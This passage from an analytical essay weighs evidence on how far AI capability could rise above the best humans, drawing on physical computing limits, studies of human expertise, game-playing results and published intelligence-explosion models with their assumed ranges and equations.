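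The sampling rule is weaker than either. Pereira introduced the weighting because humans would otherwise be untypical, so he chose the rule partly to fit the observation he then uses it to interpret. Many philosophers also prefer a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. When this rule is applied to weighted experience, the superintelligence hypothesis starts out a thousand times more likely because it contains a thousand times as much experience. This cancels the factor of one in a thousand, and the probability stays at 50%. Anyone undecided between the two rules should make a much smaller adjustment than Pereira's rule requires.

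Even without these objections, the argument is about whether superintelligence will exist, which depends on the level AI systems reach and not only on the ceiling. In the earlier illustration, there is a 50% chance that the ceiling is high enough and a 20% chance that AI systems pass the threshold if it is. Learning for certain that they never will would lower the chance of a high enough ceiling only from 50% to 44%, because they would probably fail to pass the threshold even if the ceiling were high enough.

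The effect is larger if the conclusion applies to other civilisations, as Pereira intends. If ten civilisations each had an independent 20% chance of building superintelligence if it was possible, and none ever did, the probability that the ceiling is high enough for superintelligence would fall from 50% to about 10%. Pereira's claim is weaker, since he allows that superintelligence may be rare rather than nonexistent.

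His reasoning also would not produce a light tail. Let M be the amount of superintelligent experience as a multiple of all human-like experience, and suppose M has a Pareto distribution with α = 1. For a given M, the probability of finding oneself human is 1/(1 + M). Updating on being human lowers the chance that M exceeds 100 from 1% to about 0.016%, but the tail still follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/M². Being human counts as one random draw, and one draw raises the tail index by one, as in the tank problem.

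## What does the evidence show about room above the best humans?

Nobody has observed the ceiling, but measurements and proofs can narrow down where it lies. The light-tailed exponential prior and the heavy-tailed Pareto prior described earlier both give a 10% chance of a ceiling above ten times the best human level. For a ceiling above a hundred times that level, the exponential prior gives a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and the Pareto prior gives 1%. Evidence that the ceiling is a little above the best humans fits both priors, and only evidence about levels well above ten times the best human level can distinguish between them.

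### What physics allows

Energy sets the most general limit on computing. A system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An older figure, Bremermann's limit, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, although Lloyd notes that critics have faulted the reasoning behind such earlier limits.

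The brain's computing power is far below Lloyd's limit. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic, per second) would be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Lloyd's limit is some 30 orders of magnitude higher, even allowing many elementary operations for each step of arithmetic.

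No one could build anything like Lloyd's computer from ordinary materials. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, compares its contents to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. In ordinary matter, switching more than about 10¹⁵ times a second takes more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than that.

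A cap 30 orders of magnitude above the brain has almost no effect on either prior. It is also a poor guide to useful capability, because computing power is an input. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude in computing power would add only about 100 variables to the largest solvable version of the exponentially hard search problems described earlier, but it would raise useful output by 30 orders of magnitude if output is proportional to computing power.

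Landauer's principle gives a tighter limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so the brain, which uses about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain uses enough energy per operation to erase about 7 million bits. If each operation required erasing a thousand bits, a machine could be at most about 7,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain, unless it used reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

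Existing chips have not clearly overtaken the brain on this measure. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for a 16-bit operation in a modern chip at about 150 femtojoules, while Carlsmith's figure implies about 20 for the brain. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as the operation itself. The comparison is loose because Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, implies anywhere from 2,000 down to 0.2 femtojoules per operation.

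Sandberg also fitted S-shaped curves to past improvements in operations per second per dollar to estimate how much further the price of computing could fall. His median estimate was about 20 more orders of magnitude, with a 95% chance of at least 5.

The upper half of that distribution is hard to reconcile with Landauer's principle. Carlsmith gives the example of a V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 and performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Over three years, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of the purchase price. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity to erase at most about 10²⁸ bits. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the cost of electricity would limit further improvement to about ten orders of magnitude. Going beyond that would take reversible computing or much cheaper energy. The curves were fitted to a trend that had not yet levelled off, so they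 are weak evidence of where it will.

### A lower bound from faster hardware

Physics also gives a good reason to think the ceiling is high, at least for work that is all thinking. Human brains exist, so the computation they perform is physically possible. A machine that performed the same computation on faster hardware would think faster, even if its methods were no better than the brain's.

The difference in speed between brains and computers could be large. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, whereas Sandberg reports that semiconductor devices can switch in about a trillionth of a second. Even fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres. Optical fibres carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so a signal could cross a 30-metre machine room in about a seven-thousandth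 of a millisecond.

These ratios don't measure intelligence, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using many at once, with between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections among its neurons. But existing machines are highly parallel too. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's best guess, that is enough for 400 brains. With suitable software, it might instead run one brain's computation up to 400 times faster.

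Carlsmith stresses that writing that software may be extremely difficult. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but not to think it impossible. If the argument is sound, a machine could do at least a hundred days of human thinking in one day, and the ceiling for pure thinking is at least a hundred times the human level.

This counts heavily against the exponential prior on this scale. Anyone who gives the argument even a 1% chance of being sound must give a hundredfold ceiling at least a 1% probability, a billion times what the exponential prior gives it. The Pareto prior's 1% also looks low, since the argument seems considerably more likely than that to be right.

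### Work that has to wait for the world

Most important work also involves waiting. Suppose a research project takes a human team 100 days, including five for experiments that nobody can speed up. Even a machine that thinks infinitely fast would need those five days, so it could finish at most 20 times faster. In general, if a share s of the time goes to steps that nobody can speed up, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s. Engineers use this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

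Extra processors also help some computations much less than others. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a list of numbers, which many processors can do in pairs. They can add a million numbers in 20 rounds instead of 999,999 successive steps. But they can't divide the calculation of how three bodies move under one another's gravity in this way, because each step requires the result of the one before.

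Physical equipment is slower still. Sandberg points out that large machines respond slowly and that a sensor that takes readings too quickly picks up mostly noise, because too little light or sound arrives in each interval. An hour-long experiment would feel like 114 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

How heavy a tail this allows depends on what people believe about s. Someone who has no idea how much of the work is unavoidable waiting might treat every share between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The probability that the greatest possible speed-up exceeds x is then the probability that s is below 1/x, so

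P(speed-up > x) = 1/x.

This is exactly the Pareto prior with α = 1. Someone certain that waiting takes up at least 1% of the time must instead cut the distribution off at a hundredfold speed-up. The tail therefore depends on whether the share of time spent on unavoidable waiting could be very close to zero.

People could learn something about that share by recording how researchers spend their time, but the records would show only how much waiting current methods involve. A more capable system might choose better experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations. The share could be tiny for mathematics and much of software, but it is probably large for testing whether a drug is safe over ten years.

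### Differences among human experts

Whether a machine could think better than a person, and not just faster, is harder to establish. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) approached the question through research on human expertise. He treated intelligence as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions will best serve a goal. He concluded that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

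One of Sotala's main arguments is that the constraints on human brains have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, brains use a lot of energy, neurons signal slowly, and wiring takes up a growing share of a brain's volume as it gets larger. He expects the benefits of greater intelligence to diminish sharply at some point, but sees no obvious reason for that point to match the limits of our biology.

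He also cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, in which those at the top of the most able 1% did better than those at the bottom of it. If extra ability stopped mattering near the top of the human range, the two groups should have done about equally well.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
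| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

The patent figures show no sign of levelling off. If ability is normally distributed, the median members of the last three groups are about 2.4, 3.0 and 3.9 standard deviations above the average. The share with patents then rises about 2.9-fold per standard deviation between the first two of these groups, and by almost the same factor between the last two. However, these groups come from different cohorts, and talented people may get better opportunities. The pattern suggests that more ability would continue to help somewhat beyond the human range, but it doesn't show how far.

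The physicist Stephen Hsu calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence, as Alexander (2017) reports in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. A simple model shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that 10,000 independent genetic variants each add or subtract one unit of ability with equal probability. The standard deviation across the population is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 units. Someone with every favourable variant would be 10,000 units above average, or a hundred standard deviations.

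The model's weak point is its assumption that the effects keep adding up. No one has observed a person even ten standard deviations above average, and variants that help separately might interfere with one another when combined. But the model shows that a light-tailed distribution among people is compatible with a very high ceiling. Among eight billion people, the most able would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average, even though the same design would allow a hundred.

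The evidence from forecasting is mixed. An early version of Sotala's paper (2016) describes a tournament in which the best forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, these superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year, they had reached 0.07, so even perfect foresight could have improved their score by only another 0.07. But professional forecasters scored only about 35 out of 100 on the other scale described earlier, so the apparent room for improvement depends heavily on the choice of questions.

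The differences look larger when measured by how far ahead people can predict. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Sotala suggests that limited working memory holds people back, since their mental simulations tend to include only about three causes and six steps. He describes a professor who predicted the development of Poland's economy fairly well using three causes, while less capable experts named only two and simulated nothing. A machine could handle thousands of causes, but going from two to three may help far more than going from three to a thousand, particularly if the remaining causes are unpredictable.

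The early version concluded that limits on prediction "do not seem to pose much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI's capabilities. The revised paper's abstract drops this claim and keeps only the modest one that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. The evidence on experts supports the modest claim well. It makes ceilings just above the human level less likely, but it gives little help in choosing between the exponential and Pareto priors.

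### What the width of the human range implies

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the differences between humans. In his view, the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If humans occupy such a narrow band on a long scale, it is easy to imagine much more room above them.

AI Impacts collected evidence that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. In one study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Chess programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800, and programs for Go and checkers also took decades to cross most of the human range.

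But Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that one level of ability can be much harder to build than another, even when the brains that produce them are similar. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon. Building the first car that can go faster than two miles an hour takes far longer, even though the slow rocket cars look almost identical to the fast ones. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, less able people are like the broken cars, and we can learn little from the variation about how hard it would be to improve on the best design.

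Both sides were mainly arguing about how quickly AI would pass through the human range. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* notes that even a narrow range would not show how long AI takes to cross it. The width of the range also does not show how far the scale continues above it, a question AI Impacts explicitly left aside. Grace thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but did not see how the similarity of human brains supported that view.

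Alexander tried to explain the wide human range by supposing that humans are enormously more intelligent than other animals. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. Evolution would then have raised intelligence greatly in a short time, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He acknowledged that the analogy did not fit chess programs or self-driving cars, which had taken a lot of work to improve.

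People have therefore inferred plenty of room above the best humans both from a narrow human range and from a wide one. If both inferences were good, no finding about the width could count against a high ceiling, so the width couldn't be evidence for one either. Without an independent reason to accept one of these explanations, the width should leave both priors roughly unchanged.

### How far machines have passed people at games

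Games provide the clearest measurements. The strongest chess programs have Elo ratings of around 3600, about 800 points above the best humans, which corresponds to an expected score of about 99% against them. The gap is approximate because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

Strong chess players had underestimated how much room there was above them. In the 1920s, the world champion José Raúl Capablanca feared that masters would soon understand chess so well that almost every game would end in a draw, and proposed playing on a larger board. He may have been right that perfect play leads to a draw, but people were much further from perfect play than he thought. Chess programs don't play perfectly either. One of Alexander's readers pointed out in 2017 that the best of them still misjudged some defensive positions that humans could solve.

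The history of Go shows that a machine's performance below the human level is a poor guide to how it will perform above it. In 1997, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to another of Alexander's readers, a later version won 50 games in a row against top professionals while running on a single machine.

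Fifty straight wins put a lower limit on the program's lead but no upper limit. If we start by treating every win probability as equally likely, we can be 95% confident that the true probability is above 94%, a lead of at least about 490 Elo points. A program that wins 100 games for every one it loses would win 50 straight about 61% of the time, and a program that never loses would do so every time. The streak is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the perfect program as with the hundred-to-one program.

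Checkers has a known ceiling. Researchers solved the game in 2007 by proving that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw, so no AI system, however intelligent, can beat a perfect program. The best human players already drew most of their games against one another, so a perfect program has only a small advantage over them.

| Task | Lead of machines over the best people | Room above the machines |
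|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None | None |
| Checkers | Small | None |
| Chess | About 100 to 1 in odds | Some, amount unknown |
| Go | At least 16 to 1 in odds | Unknown |
| Arithmetic | About 10¹⁴ times as fast | Several orders of magnitude |

The figure for arithmetic compares a V100 with a person who does one sum a second. The rows use different scales, so an average of them would not be meaningful, but they show that headroom can range from nothing to at least 14 orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Someone who knew only about board games would expect a much narrower spread than someone who also knew about arithmetic. If the ceiling for general capability resembles a draw from such a varied collection, a heavy-tailed prior describes it better than a light-tailed one. The collection is too small and too arbitrary to support a particular tail index.

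### Perfect scores and stalled progress

A system that answers every question on a test may still be below the ceiling of the ability being tested. If it solves all 50 problems in a test, the same arithmetic as for the Go games lets us be fairly confident that it would solve more than 94% of similar problems, but we learn almost nothing about harder ones. Computer scientists proved that checkers has a ceiling by ruling out every better strategy, but a perfect test score doesn't rule out better performance on questions harder than those in the test.

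Most open-ended work offers no such proof. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test, described earlier, includes items far harder than those the strongest model could usually solve, so it could still measure a great deal of improvement. But if AI fails the hardest items, that doesn't mean it has reached a limit.

Stalled progress can be equally misleading. In 2017, Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers. Companies have since put driverless taxis into regular service, so whatever held them up was not a permanent ceiling. He also considered that a machine might seem to be at the human level when it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped badly with ice and animals running into the road. The average of such abilities could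 stay near the human level for years, then rise quickly once engineers fixed the weakest part.

In some tasks, machines have passed people only slightly. Sotala cites a study in which a program that used people's Facebook likes judged their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. The small lead could mean that personality is hard for anyone to predict, or that likes contain too little information. Sotala expected a more sophisticated program to get more out of the same data. A small lead is evidence of a low ceiling for a task only if people have already tried hard to extend the lead with better methods and more data.

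### Are the tasks that people measure a fair sample?

One of Alexander's readers observed that people arrange contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a plausible chance, so the tasks compared are not a random selection. Nobody holds a contest at compiling spreadsheets, because the computer would win easily, or at political charm, because in 2017 the computer would have had no chance. This leaves out the largest leads on both sides. If people stopped comparing themselves with machines whenever the lead exceeded a hundred to one, even an extremely heavy tail would never appear in the results.

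Another bias is that a list of measured successes may make AI look more generally capable than it is. Sotala notes that the fields easiest for AI to master are those with clear, objective measures of success. Performance is also easiest to measure in these fields. A chess game has a winner and a mathematical proof is either valid or not, but there is no agreed score for managing a company or teaching a class.

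The quality of feedback affects human performance too. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Those who perform well include weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and accountants, while those who perform badly include clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may never find out.

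People may perform poorly in a field because it is unpredictable, in which case no machine can do much better. They may also perform poorly because they have had too little feedback to learn its patterns, in which case a machine that can study millions of cases might do far better. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork and intuition, and became reliable only after scientists developed better theories. Anyone who measured forecasters' accuracy before then could easily have mistaken their ignorance for a limit on how well weather can be predicted.

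Many of the abilities that would matter most in a struggle for control, such as judging people, planning strategy and anticipating political events, are in fields with poor feedback. Results from chess or mathematics are weak evidence about the ceiling in those fields. Someone could reasonably hold a heavy-tailed prior over mathematical ability, where evidence of headroom is strong, and be much less certain about political strategy, where nobody knows how close the best humans are to the limit.

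## What ceilings do published forecasts assume, and what happens when the range is widened?

Anyone who forecasts how far an intelligence explosion would go has to assume something about where it would stop. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden state their assumption in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate that after AI systems take over AI research, software could become another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient before reaching its effective limits.

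These limits are lower than the ceiling of AI capability, because Davidson and Houlden hold the amount of hardware fixed, and more and better chips could take AI further. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers improvements in chips as well as software, and suggests that effective compute might grow by 20 to 30 OOMs before reaching physical limits.

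### A feedback loop with a limit

The model starts when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, better software means more research labour, which produces better software. Computing power stays constant.

Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. If r is above 1, the research workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling takes

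2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. The median estimate of p is 0.3. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and with r = 0.6 it takes about 15% more.

Davidson and Houlden began their estimate of r with data on computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 4 to allow for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would stop growing and the easiest improvements would already have been made. Their final distribution is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1.

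With r above 1 and no limit, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To avoid this, the model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the effective limits. Suppose r starts at r₀ and software has covered a fraction u of the distance to the limits, measured in OOMs. Then

r = r₀(1 − u),

and progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens at u = 1 − 1/r₀.

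Acceleration ends after one sixth of the distance to the limits if r₀ = 1.2, and after 72% if r₀ = 3.6. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range, it ends after 1.8 and 7.9 orders of magnitude, respectively. The limits therefore affect the speed of progress long before AI gets near them.

The steady decline in r is an assumption that Davidson and Houlden say could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was within one OOM of limits 11 OOMs away, progress would accelerate for 10 OOMs instead of 1.8. The pace would rise about sixteenfold instead of about 1.3-fold, so the way returns diminish can matter as much as the distance to the limit.

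### Where the range of 6 to 16 OOMs comes from

The first of the estimate's two parts is the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes 10²⁸. That would make AI training 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and they widen this to a range of 2 to 6.

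The second part is how far software could improve on human learning. They list seven possible advantages and estimate a gain for each.

| Advantage over human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
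| Combining the best variations among humans | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Some of these figures can be traced to a calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ data points, assuming one per second for 30 years. Under one rule for training language models efficiently, a model should get about 20 data points per adjustable parameter. If synapses count as parameters, the brain gets about two million times too little data. Training a model to the same performance at that ratio would take 4 to 5 OOMs less computation. The range for this item starts as low as 10 because the brain may not follow the rule.

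Multiplying the seven lower figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the upper ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they reduced it to 10. Including the gap to human learning brings the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

That reduction excludes some outcomes that the list allows. If each gain, and the gap to human learning, is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range in OOMs, independently of the others, the total exceeds 16 OOMs about 5% of the time. Overlap between the gains would lower this figure, but the model treats every distance above 16 OOMs as impossible.

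### What the limits do to the results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing random values for the four uncertain quantities. At least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year in 57% of the runs, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18% of the runs, and within four months in 12%.

To see what the limits contribute, we need to convert OOMs into the doublings that the model counts. The paper's assumptions imply about 8 doublings per OOM, rather than the 3.3 that make up a literal tenfold increase. The paper equates an OOM with a year of AI progress, because effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. It also assumes that software accounts for half of that progress and has been doubling every three months. At that rate, software alone would take two years, or 8 doublings,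 to produce a year of AI progress.

Most of the difference between 3.3 and 8 is intentional. More efficient training also produces more capable systems, so the paper counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies. That gives 6.6 doublings per OOM. The rest comes from rounding, because the underlying assumptions imply that effective compute grows sixteenfold a year instead of tenfold.

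The published results are consistent with 8 doublings per OOM but not with 3.3. Ten years of progress requires 80 doublings, and at 3.3 per OOM even a limit 16 OOMs away would allow only 53, so the chance of ten years' progress in one year would be zero instead of the published 18%. At 6.6 per OOM, ten years of progress would require limits at least 12 OOMs away, compared with 10 at 8 per OOM. The chance of limits that distant would drop from 60% to 40%, so the 18% is probably a little high even on the paper's own assumptions.

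The 57% depends much less on the limits. Three years of progress in one year means 24 doublings, which requires software to progress at six times its recent pace. The model draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, again giving equal ratios equal weight, so the speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least 6. This chance is close to 57% even before any acceleration or slowdown is included. The nearest possible limit is 6 OOMs away, twice the distance needed.

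Ten years of progress in one year requires very fast progress and limits at least 10 OOMs away. If the pace stayed constant, this would take an initial speed-up of 20, which has a 17% chance. Acceleration can make up for a smaller initial speed-up, but only if the limits are far enough away to let it continue.

The model allows at most 16 years of progress, however high r is and however fast progress begins. Yet its prior over the effective limits is hardly pessimistic, since it gives a 50% chance of an improvement of at least 11 OOMs. A Pareto prior with α = 1 over the same improvement would give a chance of one in a hundred billion.

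Even the nearest limit leaves room for a millionfold gain, so superintelligence isn't confined to the tail. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what such a gain might mean. Starting from 30,000 systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, there would be 30 million systems thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each system and the top experts would be about three times the gap between the top experts and the median expert.

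Those systems would do the equivalent of 3.6 billion years of thinking each year. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it can outperform at least 100,000 person-years of expert work in a year, so the systems would do at least 36,000 times as much thinking as that minimum. Experiments would reduce this advantage, and Greenblatt's conversion could be wrong. But anyone who accepts the conversion and the range of limits should think superintelligence is very likely possible, because even the bottom of the range allows it.

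### Why not three million?

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why better learning algorithms should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the figure, and the reader found no argument in the paper that did. The reader also worried that the equations and simulations would make casual readers think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it does.

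Raising the upper end of this one figure from 30 to 3 million adds five OOMs. The top of the final range would move from 16 to 21 OOMs if the other figures stayed the same and the earlier reduction still applied.

Davidson largely conceded the point. He called this item a catch-all for other possible improvements and said it was especially ungrounded. He had asked people how much efficiency could improve beyond the brain's, and others had then reviewed their guesses. He agreed that the real uncertainty was much greater than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions. He noted that another reader, Lukas Finnveden, had made a similar point.

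But Davidson thought the paper did contain evidence about the size of an explosion. He argued that r might already be below 1, in which case an explosion would soon fade. Even if r started above 1, it could easily fall below 1 over 10 OOMs of progress, a very large gain by historical standards. The gap between AI and human learning also provides some evidence, as do the items on the list with a visible basis. He thought even the guesses contained some information, because the people he asked might have found no large improvements beyond the brain, but they suggested several.

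His first two arguments, like Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns, concern the feasible level of capability, not the limit itself. The list of advantages does concern the limit, but it supports the lower end of the range better than the upper end. Finding several large improvements shows there is room for them, while failing to think of others is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

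The paper gave one historical reason to doubt the upper end. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains. A reader pointed out that this measures how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, while the estimated limits concern how much better a system they can train with the same computation, which might have much more room to grow. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a high upper end.

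The same reader noted that the cost of transistors had fallen by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than what evolution had produced, so their progress was weaker evidence of how far a technology could go beyond the brain. This is a fair reply, but the upper end still has little support.

### Widening the range

Davidson tested a wider range by raising the possible improvement over human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, which puts the furthest limit 22 orders of magnitude away. The chance of more than three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years' progress rose from roughly 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

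The more extreme the outcome, the more its probability depends on the top of the range. We can see this without rerunning the model. If someone keeps 90% of their probability on the original range and puts the other 10% on limits more than 16 OOMs away, the chance of ten years' progress in one year would be between 18% and 26%. The chance of twenty years' progress in one year would no longer be zero and could be as high as 10%. The first probability changes by at most a factor of one and a half, while the second comes entirely from the new tail.

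How much a distant limit speeds up progress depends heavily on r. With N doublings between the start and the limit, the pace of progress doubles

pN(1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀)

times before it peaks. The table uses p = 0.3 and 8 doublings per OOM, and treats r as falling continuously. Each entry is the peak pace as a multiple of the pace just after AI takes over the research.

| Starting value of r | Limit 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | 22 OOMs |
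|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.4 | 9 | 55 | 340 | 3,000 |
| 3.6 | 39 | 820 | 17,000 | 670,000 |

Moving the limit from 6 to 22 OOMs raises the peak pace by less than 50% if r starts at 1.2, but multiplies it by about 17,000 if r starts at 3.6. A heavy-tailed prior over the distance to the limit therefore has a large effect on the fastest scenarios only if r has a good chance of being well above 1.

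The largest entries shouldn't be taken literally. With the median initial speed-up of 8, software starts out doubling every 11 days. If r starts at 3.6 and the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away, software would double about once a minute at its peak, and nobody could train and test a new system in that time. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which training time had to halve whenever the pace doubled, but the main results barely changed.

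The distance to the limits also influenced the forecast's estimate of r. One downward adjustment assumed that r would fall from 1.7 to zero over 10 OOMs, losing 0.5 in the roughly 3 OOMs of progress before AI takes over. If the distance were 20 OOMs, r would lose only about 0.25 in that period and would be around 1.45 when AI takes over. Progress would then accelerate over 31% of the remaining distance instead of 17%. Widening the range for the limits without also adjusting r therefore understates the effect.

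Another version of the model gives some idea of what happens when both the limits and r change. It begins before AI has fully taken over research, so it uses limits 9 to 19 OOMs away and a median r of 1.7. The chance of three years' progress in one year is 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years' progress rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more aggressive values for both.

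### Models that have no limit

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same kind of feedback loop. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In their main equation, software quality A grows at the rate

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε),

where c is a constant and ε is positive whenever r is above 1. With the central estimate, r = 1.386, software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, report that Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, and accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

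Leaving out the limit matters little in Chan and colleagues' example. Software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about seventeen months. The result is a 512-fold improvement, or 2.7 OOMs, which is less than half the distance to the nearest limit in Davidson and Houlden's range. People with very different priors over the ceiling could therefore accept the forecast.

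Li and colleagues study a random version of this loop, in which improvements arrive at unpredictable times. Software is certain to become infinite eventually if r is above 1, and otherwise never does. Most of the uncertainty about the date comes from not knowing r. When software is growing at rate g, the expected wait until it becomes infinite is about 1/(εg), which exceeds t only if ε is below 1/(gt). If small positive values of ε are about equally likely, the probability that the expected wait exceeds t is proportional to 1/t.

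The waiting time therefore has the same tail as a Pareto distribution with α = 1, and its mean is infinite even though the explosion is certain to happen. The heavy tail again comes from an unknown parameter, in this case r. If r were known exactly, the random timing of improvements would give only a light, exponential tail.

To illustrate this, Li and colleagues chose a prior for r that matches one published range, 0.73 to 2.09. Under this prior, the chance that r is above 1 is 74%. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of exceeding ten. They stress that these numbers are not forecasts of AI development.

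A heavy tail over waiting times has a different effect from a heavy tail over the ceiling. Heavy-tailed waiting times make long delays more likely, so they lower the probability that AI reaches an extreme level by any given date. Calling a model of an intelligence explosion heavy-tailed is therefore ambiguous unless you say which quantity has the heavy tail.

The equation also shows that the timing of progress can reveal little about a distant limit. In the version without randomness, software becomes infinite after 16.65 months, and it reaches 10 orders of magnitude of improvement only about an hour and a half before that. A hard limit at that point would make the final level finite, but it would change nothing observable beforehand. Davidson and Houlden's limit slows progress from the start only because they assume that returns decline gradually on the way to it.

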